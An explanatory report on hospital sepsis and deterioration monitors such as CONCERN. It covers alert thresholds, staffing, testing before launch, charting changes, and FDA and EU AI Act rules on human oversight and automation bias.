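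How soon patients reach intensive care after their score changes may matter as well. Columbia's researchers looked back at 54 patients in the CONCERN trial who developed sepsis and went to intensive care unexpectedly after their score changed. Those who went sooner were less likely to die, and everyone who went more than 36 hours after the change died. This is weak evidence, because the analysis was unplanned and patients who wait that long can differ from the others in many ways.

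### Fitting the threshold to the staff

Suppose the 500-bed hospital has one response nurse on duty at all times and each review takes 20 minutes. She can make 72 reviews a day, but the monitor's alerts and nurses' worry together call for about 200. If she takes the alerts in random order and doesn't know which patients nurses are worried about, she finds about 27 of every 100 deteriorations. If she goes first to patients with both signals, then to those with worry alone, and spends the rest of her time on other alerts, she finds about 54, because she uses worry to decide whom to see first.

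The monitor's threshold should depend on how much work the response nurses can take on. There is strong evidence that hospitals can't copy each other's thresholds, since the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 at the four health systems that tested Epic's revised model. Duke Regional Hospital logged 119 alerts from its model between January and March 2026, before its planned launch. The hospital is comparing these alerts with rapid response calls, cardiac arrests, intensive care transfers and deaths, and will set its thresholds based on the results and its response nurses' capacity.

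After each page about a patient, Duke also silences further pages about that patient for six hours, extended from four at the response nurses' request. The institute reports 8.7 pages a day at the main hospital, but its total of 3,966 pages in about 46 weeks works out to 12 a day, so the lower figure may describe the period after the change. A patient can get much worse in six hours, and during that time the bedside nurse's call is the only new warning the team will get.

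Fitting alert thresholds to staffing can disguise staff cuts. A hospital that halved its response team could raise the threshold, and its reports would show fewer alerts and a better positive predictive value. Managers should have to report how many deteriorations the monitor misses at the threshold they chose.

### Logging disagreements

Ward nurses see few deteriorations and often never learn how they ended, which makes it hard to develop good judgement. If the hospital records both a nurse's worry and the monitor's score, it can tell the nurse the next day what happened to that patient.

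In the example, the nurse and the monitor disagree in about 1,278 of the 10,000 patient-shifts, too many to discuss one by one. The hospital could review the 50 disagreements in which the patient deteriorated and a random sample of the rest. It should also review the 20 deteriorations that both the nurse and the monitor missed. A log of disagreements would omit these, making both the nurses and the monitor look better than they are.

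There is little evidence that such reviews improve ward nurses' judgement. The theory that skill needs rapid, clear feedback comes mostly from other occupations. The Ontario nurses did find it easier to call again after the team told them they had been right, but this does not show that their calls became more accurate.

Nurses may also resist the log, as some at an English hospital resisted electronic tracking of protocols. A hospital could send each result only to the nurse concerned and give managers ward totals.

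Reviewers could use the same log to check whose worry gets a response. A doctor may come faster for a senior nurse than for an agency nurse, and articulate, persistent relatives may get further than others. Under Martha's Rule, 60% of staff calls concerned an acute deterioration, although colleagues had not responded to the same worry. A hospital that gives more weight to concern will mostly help the people whom staff already believe, unless it compares response times by caller and by patient.

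Software that reads charting might be fairer, because the patient doesn't have to persuade anyone. Columbia's summary of the CONCERN trial reports a larger reduction in the risk of death among patients whose main language was not English (adjusted hazard ratio 0.42). Clinicians' use of the display did not differ significantly by patient demographics. But this is one subgroup in one trial whose count of deaths is open to question. The software could also disadvantage patients in a hospital where nurses check less often on those they find hard to talk to.

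### Testing before anyone was suspicious

A hospital should test a monitor on data from before its staff suspected a problem. This rule is based on one of the firmest findings in research on sepsis alerts. At Michigan, the original Epic model did no better than guessing on data from before the first sign of treatment.

Researchers have dated clinicians' suspicion of sepsis from the first order for a culture, lactate test or antibiotics, but a nurse's worry often comes earlier. A hospital that logs worry can use the time of that entry instead, at least for alerts that go to the nurse.

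The test has to come before the launch, because seeing alerts makes staff suspect that a patient is deteriorating. Duke ran its model on live data throughout 2024 without acting on the results. A silent test delays the launch, and if the monitor does save lives, some patients it could have helped will die during a year-long test. A few months may be enough at a hospital adopting a model already tested elsewhere in the same group.

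Vendors may also resist, since the figures nearly always look worse before suspicion than after it.

### When charting changes

A monitor that uses nurses' charting, as CONCERN does, works only while nurses decide for themselves what to chart. Suppose nurses at the invented hospital make an extra check whenever they are worried, and the monitor counts each extra check as a warning. The next table shows the effects of three changes in how the hospital works.

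| Change | Deteriorating patients with an extra check | Other patients with one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% | 17 |
| Managers order extra checks on a random tenth of patients | 55% | 13% | 4 |
| Short-staffed nurses skip half of their extra checks | 25% | 1.5% | 17 |
| Wearable devices chart every patient every few minutes | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Staff would soon notice padding or automation, because either would produce a flood of warnings. The effect of short staffing is harder to detect, because the remaining warnings are as accurate as before. An audit of alerts would find nothing wrong, even though the monitor now finds half as many deteriorations. The missed cases occur on the shifts with the fewest nurses, when patients are already at most risk.

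CONCERN would not fail as completely as the table suggests, because it also uses comments, notes and withheld medicines. Its extra breathing counts are the most vulnerable input, because they are informative only as long as a person has to take them.

Sarah Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, who lead the CONCERN project, argued in a 2025 article that AI should reduce nurses' low-value data entry, according to Columbia's summary. Their aim is reasonable, but the CONCERN model learned from some entries that look low-value to a manager. A hospital that automates charting should mark which entries a person made and retest the model before removing manual entries.

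Charting differs between hospitals too. Columbia's publication list includes one study that compared nurses' documentation across academic, community and rehabilitation hospitals in one health system, and another in which documentation varied with the course of the stay and the patient's other illnesses. The signal still works despite some of this variation. At a rural community hospital, CONCERN's rating agreed with expert reviewers' for 97% of 265 patients. If both had rated patients green, yellow and red in the developers' planned proportions of 88%, 10% and 2%, they would have agreed on about 78% by chance, so the result is good but less striking than it sounds.

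The simplest safeguard is to count entries per patient for each ward and shift, and to distrust the ratings when that count changes. An explicit worry score also helps, because a nurse who has no time for extra checks can still enter a score.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which clinical software to regulate as a medical device, under guidance last updated in January 2026. Under a 2016 law, software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains that the FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because people rely too much on software when they have no time to weigh other information.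 It describes two kinds of error, following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt came. A nurse who dismisses her worry when the score is low makes the second kind of error.

Automated monitors seem clearly to count as regulated devices. Faruq and Deoras's examples of devices include software that alerts staff to sepsis from information in the record, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings. Their reasoning would also cover a model such as eCARTv5, because they class software that predicts cardiovascular events over the next 24 hours as time-critical. None of their examples analyses staff behaviour, so CONCERN's status is less certain, though its warnings are meant to bring help sooner and are hard to call anything but time-critical.

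The FDA's idea of independent review differs from the independence in the two-signal example. The agency wants clinicians to understand the software's inputs, how its makers developed and validated it, and what patient information it lacks. That information helps them spot mistakes, but it doesn't give them evidence beyond what the software had, and a nurse who understands the monitor perfectly could still copy its assessment.

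Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must build high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation (European Commission, *Article 14*). On a ward, this supports the rule that a low score never cancels a nurse's concern.

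Article 14's duty to let people halt the system "in a safe state" is less straightforward for a monitor. With the monitor off, a ward is safe only if nurses still take enough measurements and can still recognise a patient who looks wrong, and years of relying on the monitor could weaken both.

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers can remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the nurse who copies the score in one shift out of ten may already know about the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. Both affect the order in which a nurse sees the score and enters her worry. The provider could build that order into the system or list it in the instructions as a step for hospitals to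 take, and Article 14 allows either.

According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, hospitals would mostly count as deployers, the EU AI Act's term for organisations that use a system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A ward nurse may meet these requirements but have little time for oversight while looking after eight patients.

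None of this binds hospitals or manufacturers yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk AI. Those for medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most clinical decision support software will be high-risk because it needs an outside body's approval under the device regulations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

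The date could matter less than it seems, because Article 14 may never fully apply to the monitors on hospital wards if proposed exemptions for medical devices pass. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations that would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, though it has an interest in the outcome because its members test products for a living.

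### Monitors outside hospitals

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, says in the privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The hospital evidence gives some idea of when oversight is likely to help with other kinds of monitor.

The overseer needs to be able to observe what the software is monitoring independently. A nurse can feel a patient's hands, and an operator at a chemical plant can walk over to a pump and listen to it. A bank employee who checks a credit score by reading the same application form has no independent information, but could get some by phoning the applicant. People beat statistical rules in only 8 of the 136 comparisons that Kahneman and Klein cite, so a second reading of the same facts will seldom add much and may make the decision worse.

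Feedback matters because an overseer who forms their own view may still be wrong. A fraud investigator soon learns whether the payments she stopped were fraudulent, but she may never hear about those she let through. Someone who decides which prisoners to release doesn't find out how those he kept in prison would have behaved. In such jobs an organisation can't assume that experience has made the overseer accurate, so it would have to follow up a random sample of the cases they passed.

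The overseer must also be able to act, and the action must be minor enough to take on weak evidence. On a ward, it makes sense to respond to either the nurse's worry or the automated score, even though 94 visits in 100 are unnecessary, because an unnecessary visit takes only 20 minutes, but the same rule would be terrible for arrests. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, the AI Act forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses, according to the *Article 14* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Separate checks keep one person's judgment from influencing the other's, which is also why a nurse should record her worry before she sees the score.
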